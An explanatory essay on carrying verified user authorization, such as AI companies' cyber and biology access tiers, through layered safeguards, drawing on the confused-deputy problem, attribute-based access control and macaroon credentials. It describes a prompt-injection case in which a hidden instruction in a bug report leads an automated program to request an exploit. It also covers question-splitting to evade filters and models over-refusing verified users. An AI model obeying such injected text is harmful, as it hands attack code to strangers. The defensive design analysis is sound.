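# How verified user authorization is carried through layered AI safeguards

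## Verified access, layered safeguards and the confused deputy

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests and run filters around the models to catch others. Since early 2026, several of these companies have made exceptions for people whose identity and work they have checked. For example, a security tester submits a passport, or an employer submits a business registration and proof of its security program, and the company relaxes the safeguards that block hacking help for everyone else. A *verified-access tier* is a level of permission that a company grants a person or organization after such checks. It covers *dual-use* help, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends.

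A tier is a database entry that has no effect unless other software acts on it. Several separate pieces of software, called *safeguard layers*, stand between a user's request and the answer, and any of them can block the request, weaken the reply or send the request somewhere else. The approval has to reach every layer that would otherwise intervene and stay tied to the person who earned it. Programmers encountered a similar problem in the 1970s on a computer shared by many customers, and one of them later gave it the name still used today, the confused deputy.

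### The same words from different people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies need the answer. The standard example in computer security is even plainer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might make before patching a program and an attacker might make before breaking into one. The only sign that the user owns the code is the word "my", which anyone can type.

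A safeguard that works from the text alone will therefore turn away some researchers, which Wybitul calls over-refusal, and help some attackers, which Wybitul calls under-refusal. Under-refusal is a bigger problem than it first appears, because an attacker can split a plainly harmful question into several that seem harmless and get each one answered separately. Filters can try to infer the user's purpose from the rest of the conversation, but the user also wrote that and could have made it misleading.

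Wybitul's remedy is to use evidence from outside the chat. Experts sort sensitive material into categories, and the company sets a check for each. Moderate risks might require an identity document, at a one-time cost under two dollars per user, and serious ones a biosafety certificate. When the model's output falls into a category, the system looks up whether the user has passed the check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, outlines a similar arrangement, in which many people can use the full model and the system checks permission only when a request involves a dual-use ability.

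Wybitul argues that verified access can only help with over-refusals, because the company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. A legitimate user is either refused as before or gains access by verifying, and safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. This is a good argument, but it depends on two assumptions. The approval must work at every layer, or a verified user can still be refused. It must also apply only to that user's requests, or strict checks do little to protect safety.

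Verification also has a limit that better engineering won't fix. A passport establishes who someone is, and a certificate suggests what they do for a living, but neither establishes what they intend to do or whether they own the server they want to attack. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which makes wider access depend on better evidence about the user, the target systems and the authorization for the work.

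### The programs so far

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the firm Persona processed, according to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Security teams that needed more permissive models could request an invitation to use them. On April 14, OpenAI added further tiers and began extending the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant OpenAI trained to refuse less security work, according to the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

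OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current names, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and other work that resembles an attack. Individuals can apply for Blue if they use a physical security key; OpenAI now takes applications for Red only from businesses and other organizations. The effect of each label depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for instance, but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

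Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program arrived in April 2026 alongside the model Claude Opus 4.7, according to a red-team practitioner's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026). It had a single level of access until October 6, when the company divided it into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can hold it |
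|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 people each |
| Specialized Access | The same kind of testing on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, up to 25 people each, after a review with the US government |

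Some activities stay off limits at every level, among them extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

Google's later program is for a narrower group. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) announced the Fairwind Program on September 2 for governments, critical infrastructure operators and large technology platforms, with more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the conditions: a background check on the organization, a login for each user, access only for internal security teams, and no sharing or reselling.

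Biology has followed the same pattern. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, on April 16. It opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier that lets vetted organizations use the company's general models for biological work. In late August, Anthropic reported the first participants in a life-sciences program it was setting up with the US government, and its Life Sciences Verification Program now takes applications. Approval in one field does not extend to another. Anthropic's cyber approval, for example, does not change the biology safeguards.

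Verified users sometimes get a different model, and sometimes the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, and Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, are the same underlying model. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. In this case, verification changes the systems around the model, so whether a verified user gets what the company promised depends on those systems.

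### One request and six layers

For example, a company might pay a penetration tester to break into its systems before an outsider does. The company has passed the checks for a middle tier of access modeled on Anthropic's Red Team Access. Researchers have published a flaw in web software that the company runs, and the company has installed the patch. To make sure the patch holds, which security people call validation, the tester asks the model to write a working exploit for the flaw and try it on a test copy of the company's server.

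In a May demonstration, OpenAI showed how its models respond to almost the same request at different levels of access. The prompt asked for a proof-of-concept exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in a component of React, a widely used web framework. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 either returned a warning that the system had flagged the chat or declined and offered a harmless version checker. With trusted access, the model wrote a vulnerable server, an exploit for it and a file of instructions. Trusted access did not allow a follow-up request to run a command on a live target, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out.

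The path below combines the parts that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, and a given product may order them differently or merge some of them.

The tester's request first reaches the *account gate*, the software that checks a login or an access key. The gate can look up her organization, her workspace within it and the tier that goes with that workspace without using the text of the request, but it has no information about her purpose. Mistakes at this stage can be purely clerical. Anthropic warns most customers that approval has no effect until an administrator assigns the tier to a workspace or role. If the tester has logged in to the wrong workspace, every later layer will treat her as a member of the public.

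The request then goes to the *input classifier*, a smaller AI model that scores it for danger. The classifier has only the text to go on, and a tester's text may match an attacker's word for word. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates how much such a classifier can do with text alone. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost everything biological, including, as a deliberate safety margin, questions that were very likely innocent. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, generated new training data from them and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of blocked biology requests fell by about 85%. The change benefited people asking about symptoms and lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, because in those fields a closer reading of the question does not reveal who is asking it.

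A request for a working exploit clearly falls within that blocked category, so drawing the boundary more precisely will not help the tester. The company has to either give the classifier her access tier or stop running the classifier on her requests. OpenAI did the latter in August, when Daybreak Blue removed the system-level screening from GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the classifier fires, a *router* may choose a different model. The router needs only the classifier's verdict, so unless it is built to check the user's tier as well, it will move verified users like everyone else. On Fable 5, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user can tell that the switch has happened. A router that switched models without telling the user why would produce a *silent fallback*. This could be worse for the tester than a refusal, because if the weaker model tries to build the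 exploit and fails, she may conclude that the patch works.

Then the request reaches the main model, which can also decline it. This *trained refusal* comes from the model's training, so disabling a filter doesn't turn it off. The model works only from its input: the operator's instructions, the conversation and any files. It can't see the user's access tier in the account database unless the company's software copies the tier into that input. The tester's statement that she has authorization doesn't distinguish her from an impostor, who can write the same sentence.

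OpenAI's August figures show how much this layer, the model's own training, can matter. The company tested how often each model would comply with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the results don't represent a defender's ordinary work, but they do separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's training. Without the filters, the training still stopped nearly everything that had been stopped before, so a user who didn't know how the system worked would have seen almost no change after being approved.

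An *output classifier* checks the answer as the model produces it. It has better evidence about content than the input classifier had, since an innocent-sounding request can lead to a dangerous reply. But it has no better evidence about the person asking, because the exploit that tests the company's server is the same code that would break into somebody else's. Wybitul also points out that, to keep answers fast, companies sometimes use a checking system that is less capable than the model it checks, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

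The *account monitor* works on a longer timescale. It looks for patterns across many requests, and people may review what it flags. This is why Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated flags, so Anthropic limits the program there to organizations with a special exemption from data retention. A monitor without access to the tester's tier might cut her off, because an account that writes exploits every working day looks like an attacker's. A monitor with access to her tier could compare her activity with the work she described when her employer applied. The monitor is also the layer best placed to detect that someone else has started using her account.

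### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a story from about eleven years earlier that he described as nearly true. He had worked with Tymshare, a company that sold customers time on its computers. One of the programs they could use was a compiler, which translates the code people write into a form a machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file for it to write debugging information to.

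Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record usage statistics in a file called STAT, in the same SYSX directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", a mark that let a program write to files in its home directory.

SYSX also held the company's billing information in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open the file. Because the compiler had a home files license and BILL was in its home directory, the operating system allowed the request. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, destroying them. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, but the result would have been the same either way.

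The obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could reject any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but some people were allowed to write there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could reject BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Hardy argues that the code was correct until the engineers added the license, and that to foresee the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

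According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The customer gave it the right to write to the customer's files, and the license gave it the right to write in SYSX. It should have used the license to save statistics and the customer's authority to save debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using. The system allowed whatever either source would permit. Security specialists now call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that applies automatically because of where a program runs or which user it runs as, without anyone naming it in the request.

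Tymshare's engineers repaired the system by adding an instruction that let a program "switch hats", or choose one of its two authorities before requesting a file. The compiler could then request BILL on the customer's authority alone, and the operating system would properly deny it access. OpenAI's programming interface has a loosely similar setting that specifies the Daybreak tier for a single request.

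Hardy found the repair inadequate, mostly because it did not extend well beyond the original case. Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two hats, or sets of authority. Programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files, and it was unclear how the instruction could cover them. The changes spread through the system. A program also still had to learn which file to write to and obtain permission to write to it in separate steps, and nothing kept the two consistent.

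Hardy's answer was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would have no effect. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built around capabilities, so he was partly arguing for his own design, but his diagnosis of the accident doesn't depend on that design.

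### Two ways for an approval to go wrong

The vocabulary for such cases fits AI access well. A *principal* is the person, organization or program on whose authority a request is made. A *deputy* is a program that acts for others and also has its own authority. A *confused deputy* uses one principal's authority to serve another principal's request, as the compiler used Tymshare's authority to serve a customer.

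The first fault can arise when the tester's employer also runs a customer support chatbot that sends its questions through the same account as her exploits. If a customer asks the chatbot for a working attack, the gate finds the account's tier and the other layers relax accordingly. The customer gets the tester's level of access without anyone stealing a password, because the chatbot shares her account. Both companies forbid this arrangement. OpenAI tells customers to keep Daybreak away from customer-facing traffic, and Anthropic requires separate approval for work that serves a firm's clients. Anthropic also lets developers confine a tier to one workspace, but on its Team plans the tier covers the whole organization, so only the rule keeps customers' requests apart from the tester's.

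This differs from *credential misuse*, in which a thief, a wrongly approved applicant or the account holder uses a verified account for something the company never approved. The results may look identical from outside, since in each case the wrong person, or the right person with the wrong purpose, gets dangerous help. But the two problems need largely different fixes. Hardware keys and background checks make credential misuse harder, but they would not have helped Tymshare, where, as Hardy tells it, every login was genuine.

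The second, opposite fault is a *dropped authorization*, a valid approval that some safeguard layer fails to honor. The tester has the right tier and her request falls within it, but a classifier or the model's training stops her anyway. Not every block on a verified user is a dropped authorization. Anthropic intends her to be refused if she asks for a denial-of-service attack, and a Daybreak Blue customer meets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI never extended Blue to that model. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a closer example. It was the permissive model for OpenAI's most trusted users, yet it completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the August test, and OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had run into persistent refusals.

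Layering makes this fault more likely because a request succeeds only if every layer lets it through. If five layers each accept a valid approval 95% of the time, independently of one another, the tester would get her answer only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Companies stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but this also means that any one of them can block people the company has already decided to trust.

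Tymshare had both faults. Hardy recalled that adding a clause to let programs open files in a new situation always created security holes in programs that had been safe, while tightening a clause always stopped legitimate programs from working. When he last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, the rule had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

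## Record the tier as an attribute that every layer looks up

The simplest way to make the layers treat the tester consistently is to record her tier once, in a database the AI company controls, and have each layer look it up before blocking anything. The layers then don't need to infer from her wording whether she is a professional, and nobody has to copy her approval into the settings of a classifier, a router and a monitor and keep the copies synchronized.

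A shared record of the tier is useful because the classifiers have only the text of the tester's requests, while the staff who verified her employer never see those requests. In a 2026 post on the cyber safeguards of its model Fable 5, Anthropic classes penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk dual use. The company writes that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It expected to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. If the missing fact is about a person, it makes sense to store it where every layer can read it.

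### Attributes, policies and decision points

Security specialists call this method attribute-based access control, or ABAC. The standard manual on it, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). Under the guide's definition, ABAC grants or denies a request by testing attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances against a written policy. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department = cardiology". In the guide's example, a hospital lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another cardiology nurse practitioner, someone fills in her attributes and the existing rule covers her. If she moves to another department, changing her department value ends her access.

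A policy has four kinds of input. The *subject* is whoever makes the request, here the tester. The *object* is what she wants to access, here material from the model. The *operation* is what she wants done, such as writing code or running it. The *environment* covers circumstances like the time of day, the current threat level or how she logged in. The small example policy for her below uses invented rules, though they borrow conditions from Anthropic's Red Team Access.

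```
PERMIT     if   tier = Red Team
           and  workspace purpose = internal
           and  operation = write code
           and  category = exploit development
           and  login = phishing-resistant

DENY       if   category = denial of service

OTHERWISE  apply the standard safeguards

If two rules conflict, DENY wins.
```

Hu and colleagues divide the work of applying such a policy among several components. A *policy decision point* makes the decision, and a *policy enforcement point* carries it out. A third component fetches the attributes, and a fourth lets staff write and test the rules. One decision point can serve many enforcement points. In an AI product, each safeguard layer would be an enforcement point, and a single service would decide for all of them.

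When the tester asks for her exploit, the input classifier labels the request "exploit development" and sends the label and her account number to the decision point. The decision point looks up her tier, the purpose of her workspace and her login method. The first rule applies, so it returns "permit" and the classifier lets the request through. The router gets the same answer and keeps her on the stronger model. The output classifier labels the finished code and queries the decision point too. If she then asks for a tool to flood the server with traffic, the second rule applies and the layers block the request, whatever her tier.

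This approach doesn't fit AI perfectly, because a hospital record has a type from the moment someone creates it, but a model's answer doesn't exist yet when the input classifier has to label it. The object's most important attribute is therefore another model's prediction. If the classifier mislabels the tester's exploit as malware development, the first rule won't match, and the standard safeguards will apply to her even though every layer has looked up her tier correctly.

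A policy can also check only what someone has recorded. The most useful fact about the tester's request would be who owns the server, but the policy above has no field for it. When in-house red teams apply, Anthropic requires them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, so layers have no record of authorization to look up when a particular test begins.

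### From a tier to a behavior

A "permit" has to change what a layer does, for example by opening listed categories of content. Anthropic's post sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. The company's verification program used this division when it still had a single level of access. Approval lifted the block on high-risk dual-use work but left the prohibited category closed, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. More than a year earlier, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a similar arrangement for biology, in which vetted organizations could receive exemptions from particular classifier actions and the company kept the right to turn the classifiers back on.

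The other way is to change a classifier's threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the public threshold is 0.3 and the tester's request scores 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for her tier would let the request through. Anthropic already adjusts something like this for whole models, and gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models. A company could narrow the margin only for verified users.

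Microsoft's cloud service is an older precedent. Its filters grade content as low, medium or high in severity and block medium and high by default. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could change that threshold themselves, but only approved customers could turn the filters partly or fully off.

For the tester, a list of categories is safer than a raised threshold. A threshold applies to everything the classifier scores, so a request for ransomware that scored 0.85 would also pass under her limit of 0.9. But a list requires the classifier to reliably tell neighboring categories apart, and exploit development overlaps with malware development. A company can combine the two by raising the threshold only for dual-use categories. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong approval.

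### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul's 2025 proposal applies this approach to language models. Experts would first break a field into pieces small enough to judge. "Working with a dangerous pathogen" is too broad, so they would split it into obtaining the pathogen, growing it, purifying it and operating the equipment. They would then rate each piece by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul's precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list both the weapons and their ingredients.

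In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge stays open, an identity check unlocks protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and a biosafety certificate unlocks details of viral surface proteins. When a user lacks the required credential, the response depends on the classifier's confidence. At high confidence, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. At low confidence, it may let the model write the answer but keep fuller logs and send the text for an extra safety review before the user sees it. Repeated violations could bring tighter limits. Telling users which credential they lack prevents a silent fallback. Hu and colleagues give similar advice to federal agencies, because automated decisions are harder for people to understand and appeal than a coworker's refusal to add them to a list.

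Wybitul also estimates how often this would add friction for users, using a deliberately crude case in which every question about pathogens requires verification. Based on Anthropic's published usage data, the estimate is 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Wybitul cites a rate of about 0.5% for harmless queries mistakenly refused by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters. Wybitul concludes that AI companies would probably accept this much friction.

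That may be right for the average user, who never asks about pathogens. A virologist might run into the check on nearly every question, so for her the burden depends on whether verifying once is enough or some layer keeps failing to apply the result. The figure also doesn't measure how many attackers the gate would stop. Wybitul ran no experiments, calls the framework a high-level proposal, and notes that nobody had tested any of its suggested methods for sorting answers into these risk categories. Later experiments, such as those in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), concern how to separate dual-use knowledge inside a model, not whether the layers around it will act on a database entry.

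### How Anthropic assigns a tier

Anthropic's current program works much like this, except that the tier often belongs to something other than a person. Customers who use the programming interface assign it to a *workspace*, a subdivision of their account with its own members and access keys. Enterprise customers assign it to a role. Those who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft switch it on for a linked cloud account. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic says it has adjusted the safeguards on the accounts listed there. Approval doesn't extend to the user's other accounts. Anthropic even treats a company's Claude account and its developer account as separate organizations, so each needs its own application.

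The main advantage is that Anthropic can revoke access by changing its own records, without recovering anything from users. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Revocation matters most when someone steals a key. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly on markets selling keys from organizations with exemptions. This monitoring does little good unless the company can quickly disable the stolen keys it finds.

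Central records also let Anthropic change the rules for people it has already approved. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer work with ordinary API keys, the long passwords that programs use to log in. A workspace stays inactive until it meets its tier's requirements, so Anthropic can enforce the new rule without reissuing approvals. Seat limits also need a central count, because every organization administrator counts toward a tier's limit and exceeding it suspends access in every workspace.

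If one service makes every decision, its log can provide an audit trail of the rule and attributes used for each request. Hu and colleagues warn that a system loses accountability if it records attributes but not identities. If the log recorded only that "a Red Team user" asked for an exploit, Anthropic would know only that one of up to 75 people had made the request.

### Old permissions and new requests

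A weakness of central records is that changes can take time to take effect. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises allowing about 10 minutes after an administrator changes a Daybreak setting for a workspace, and up to about 15 for an API project. When the change grants access, the delay causes only a few needless refusals. But if removing access takes as long as granting it, a dismissed contractor or a thief could keep the tester's level of access for a quarter of an hour after the company tried to end it.

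Delays like this commonly come from *caching*. Fetching an attribute across a network for every decision takes time, so systems keep a local copy and refresh it periodically. Hu and colleagues warn that the less often a system refreshes its copies, the less secure it is. They allow exceptions, such as a ship that downloads its crew's attributes before losing its connection at sea, since the crew will hardly change during the voyage. This exception doesn't apply to an AI company, because its data centers are well connected and its customers hire and dismiss people all the time.

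Google has published a detailed solution. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that checks permissions for Drive, YouTube, Calendar and hundreds of other services. It is designed to prevent what the paper calls the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document, then asks Charlie to add new material. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the permissions from before his removal, Bob can read what Charlie added.

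Checking the newest record every time would prevent this, but distant data centers would have to coordinate constantly, which is slow and prone to interruption. Zanzibar instead uses a small token called a *zookie*. When Charlie saves the new material, Zanzibar issues a zookie containing the current time, and the application stores it with the document. The application sends the zookie with later checks on that version, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least as recent as the zookie. Since Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved anything, that data will include the removal. For older documents, Zanzibar can use an older copy of the permissions.

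Most checks can therefore use a nearby copy. Requests with zookies more than ten seconds old outnumbered those with newer ones by about a hundred to one. Zanzibar answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds while handling more than 10 million requests of all kinds per second. A model usually takes seconds to write an answer, so looking up a tier at every layer should usually add little delay.

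Zanzibar's method would need some changes for AI. Several layers check the same request in quick succession, so while a change is spreading, the account gate might read the new record and the output classifier the old one. Zanzibar avoids this kind of split within a single check by evaluating all its parts as of one moment. An AI company could have the gate choose a time and make every later layer use the tier as it stood then. The layers would all use the same tier, but it would be out of date if the chosen time came before the contractor's removal.

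To prevent that, the company also needs to limit how old a record may be. Zookies set this limit for stored documents, but a newly written exploit has no earlier version to attach a zookie to, so the company would have to choose a fixed limit, such as ten seconds. The technology doesn't require a limit as long as 15 minutes. Ten seconds seems achievable because Google's regional copies could usually serve requests that needed data no more than about ten seconds old.

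A central service can also fail, and layers that can't reach it must either apply the standard safeguards, which drops every verified user's authorization at once, or use their last saved copy and risk honoring an authorization that has been revoked. Good engineering can make such failures rare. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar's availability was above 99.999% over three years, with less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter.

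### Layers that never check

Recording a tier in a database doesn't ensure that every layer checks it. Engineers under pressure to stop a new attack may add a classifier that blocks exploit code for everyone, including the tester whose tier is correctly recorded. Access can also depend on which programming interface a request goes through. For example, an organization approved for Daybreak Red can get reduced refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through its Chat Completions interface. OpenAI documents that gap, so customers can plan around it, but a gap that nobody had noticed would look to the tester like an ordinary refusal.

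The best reply is to take the decision away from the layers. Hu and colleagues write that organizations commonly run decision points as separate services so that each application doesn't need its own. If classifiers could only output a category and a score, and could not block a request without a result from the decision point, engineers could not add one that bypassed the tier. They could still create a category and forget to write a rule for it, and the policy above would then apply the standard safeguards to verified users. But the omission would be in one place, where staff could test for it and find it.

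A centralized policy can become as complicated as Hardy's rule for opening files, but people can examine all of it in one place. At Google, the file that defines a service's permissions has a median length of nearly 500 lines.

The model's own training is harder to adapt. Even if the company's software copies the tier into the model's input, the model must have learned to act on it. Wybitul grants that developers could train models to use verified information this way, but expects the result to be more opaque and less modular than a change to external filters. This is a serious gap in the central-record view, because in OpenAI's August test the model's training stopped nearly every advanced request even without the filters.

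### Everything in the workspace

The remaining objection is again Hardy's ambient authority problem. Even when every lookup works, a tier attached to a workspace covers all requests from that workspace, including those the tester didn't write.

Suppose one of her colleagues sets up a nightly program in the red team's workspace to summarize bug reports from the public. A stranger submits a report with a hidden instruction to write an exploit and include it in a reply. The program passes the text to the model, each layer looks up the workspace, and the decision point returns the Red Team tier every time. Nobody has stolen a key, and no layer has malfunctioned. Reliable lookups make this worse, because a layer that ignored the tier might have blocked the exploit. The underlying problem, which Hu and colleagues identify, is that when access depends on a program's credentials, the system cannot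 tell which person the program is acting for.

Anthropic addresses this by keeping workspaces narrow. Customers can't assign a tier to the default workspace, where unsorted traffic tends to collect. Anthropic tells them to add only people who need the access, to keep each tier in a separate workspace, role or cloud account, and to send their own customers' traffic elsewhere. This would limit the damage from many mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the nightly program, which handles the company's own bug reports and could reasonably count as internal work.

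A company could also add other ABAC conditions to the policy, such as requiring a person to be present at the keyboard, which would exclude the nightly program. Such conditions work for situations that someone has foreseen, but Hardy's engineers kept encountering unforeseen ones. A more general precaution is to apply standard safeguards unless a request explicitly specifies the tier, as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Terra on its programming interface. A program that only summarizes reports doesn't need the tier, so its requests wouldn't specify it and the ordinary filters would apply to the stranger's instruction.

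That precaution fails if the program needs the tier for its own work. For example, the red team might have it write a test exploit to reproduce each reported bug. The program would then have a good reason to request Red Team access every night, and the stranger's instruction would arrive under the same request. Looking up the workspace again would not help, because its only database entry is correct. To tell the stranger's instruction from the team's, the system would need information about the individual request, such as a signed token stating what the team had authorized the program to do.

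## Carry the authority inside the request

The nightly program goes wrong because its authority comes from where it runs. The capability approach in computer security would attach the permission to the request instead. The team would grant Red Team access only to the requests that need it, and the program's other requests would have no special permission. Each request would identify whose authority applied, in a form that users couldn't forge, so the safeguard layers would not have to infer it.

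### Names and permissions

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defends capabilities against three misconceptions. One is that capabilities and access lists are two ways of writing down the same facts. Textbooks encourage this belief with a table like the one below, adapted from the paper.

| | Password file | File "foo" | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
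| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access control list is one column of the table, stored with the file. The list for "foo" contains Alice and Carol. A capability system stores the rows instead, so Alice holds one capability for reading the password file and another for writing to "foo". Both methods record the same table, so they look equivalent.

Miller and colleagues reply that the table is only a snapshot, which leaves out how permissions change and how a program asks for access. When the permission is stored with the file, Alice's program has to refer to the file by name, and anyone can type the name "foo". A capability can both identify the file and permit its use. The paper calls this property "no designation without authority", meaning that whoever can refer to a resource can also use it. Access lists can't have this property because they keep names and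 permissions separate. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing file because a customer supplied the file's name and the compiler used its own permission to write to it.

A second, weaker property, "no ambient authority", requires a program to select the authority it is using. The paper compares ambient authority to a door that opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. Requiring keys is not enough if the program tries every key it has, because it may still open the billing file for a customer. The first property rules this out because presenting a capability is the only way to mention a file, so every request specifies the authority it uses.

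Someone has to keep an access list up to date, so in practice these lists cover long-lived accounts rather than individual running programs. A capability system can give each running program its own permissions, so the nightly program wouldn't need the whole workspace's tier.

Alan Karp, who has also published on capabilities, defined the term in Miller's (2026) mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp complained that people working on the safety of AI agents often misunderstand the problem. They propose checking inputs or giving programs as few permissions as possible, but Karp thinks limiting permissions solves other problems. With a smaller workspace, for example, the nightly program still couldn't tell the team's requests from the stranger's.

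This argument is strong for operating systems but applies only partly to AI. The tester asks for an exploit in English, which anyone can type. No company can hand out references to "exploit code" and make the words useless to everyone else. It can do this for things around the model, such as the test server where the model runs the code. For the model's answers, a company can get the weaker property and then try to keep the permission attached to the request. Miller and colleagues put signed certificates in this intermediate class, because a program must choose which certificate to present but can name a resource without having one.

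### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can weaken without asking the issuer. A macaroon is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever presents it, like the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. But it also includes a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "read only" or "before 6 p.m."

The design relies on a standard function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message or work backward from a code to the key. A macaroon chains these codes together:

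```
sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, caveat_1)
sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, caveat_2)
...
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

Here *K* is a secret key that only the issuing service has, and *id* is a public label that lets the service look up *K*. Each code becomes the key for the next step. The finished macaroon contains the label, the caveats and only the last code.

Suppose the AI company gives the tester's team a macaroon for its tier with one caveat, "field = cyber", which produces the code sig_1. The team wants the nightly program to reproduce reported bugs and do nothing else, so the team adds the caveat "purpose = reproduce reported bugs" and computes sig_2 using sig_1 as the key. It then gives the program the longer list of caveats and sig_2, but keeps sig_1 to itself.

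The program can add a third caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the second. Removing it would require presenting sig_1, and finding sig_1 from sig_2 means recovering an HMAC key from its output. Rewording the second caveat also fails, because the company recomputes the whole chain from *K* and the listed caveats, and the last code would no longer match. Adding a broad caveat such as "any purpose" doesn't help either, because a request must satisfy every caveat on the list.

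Passing on a credential with less authority than one holds is called *attenuation*. With a macaroon, the team can compute a narrower credential itself, limited to one program or one night, instead of asking an administrator for a new access list entry. López-Alt (2013) studied the cryptography formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt proved three versions secure.

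A caveat can also require proof from someone else. That proof might establish whether the server's owner has authorized today's test, a fact missing from the tier database. The AI company could add a caveat that requires confirmation from the approval system of the tester's employer. To do so, it picks a new random key and encrypts two copies of it. It encrypts one copy, together with the condition "test of server 12 approved today", so that only the approval system can read it. It encrypts the other with the macaroon's current code, which the company can recompute later.

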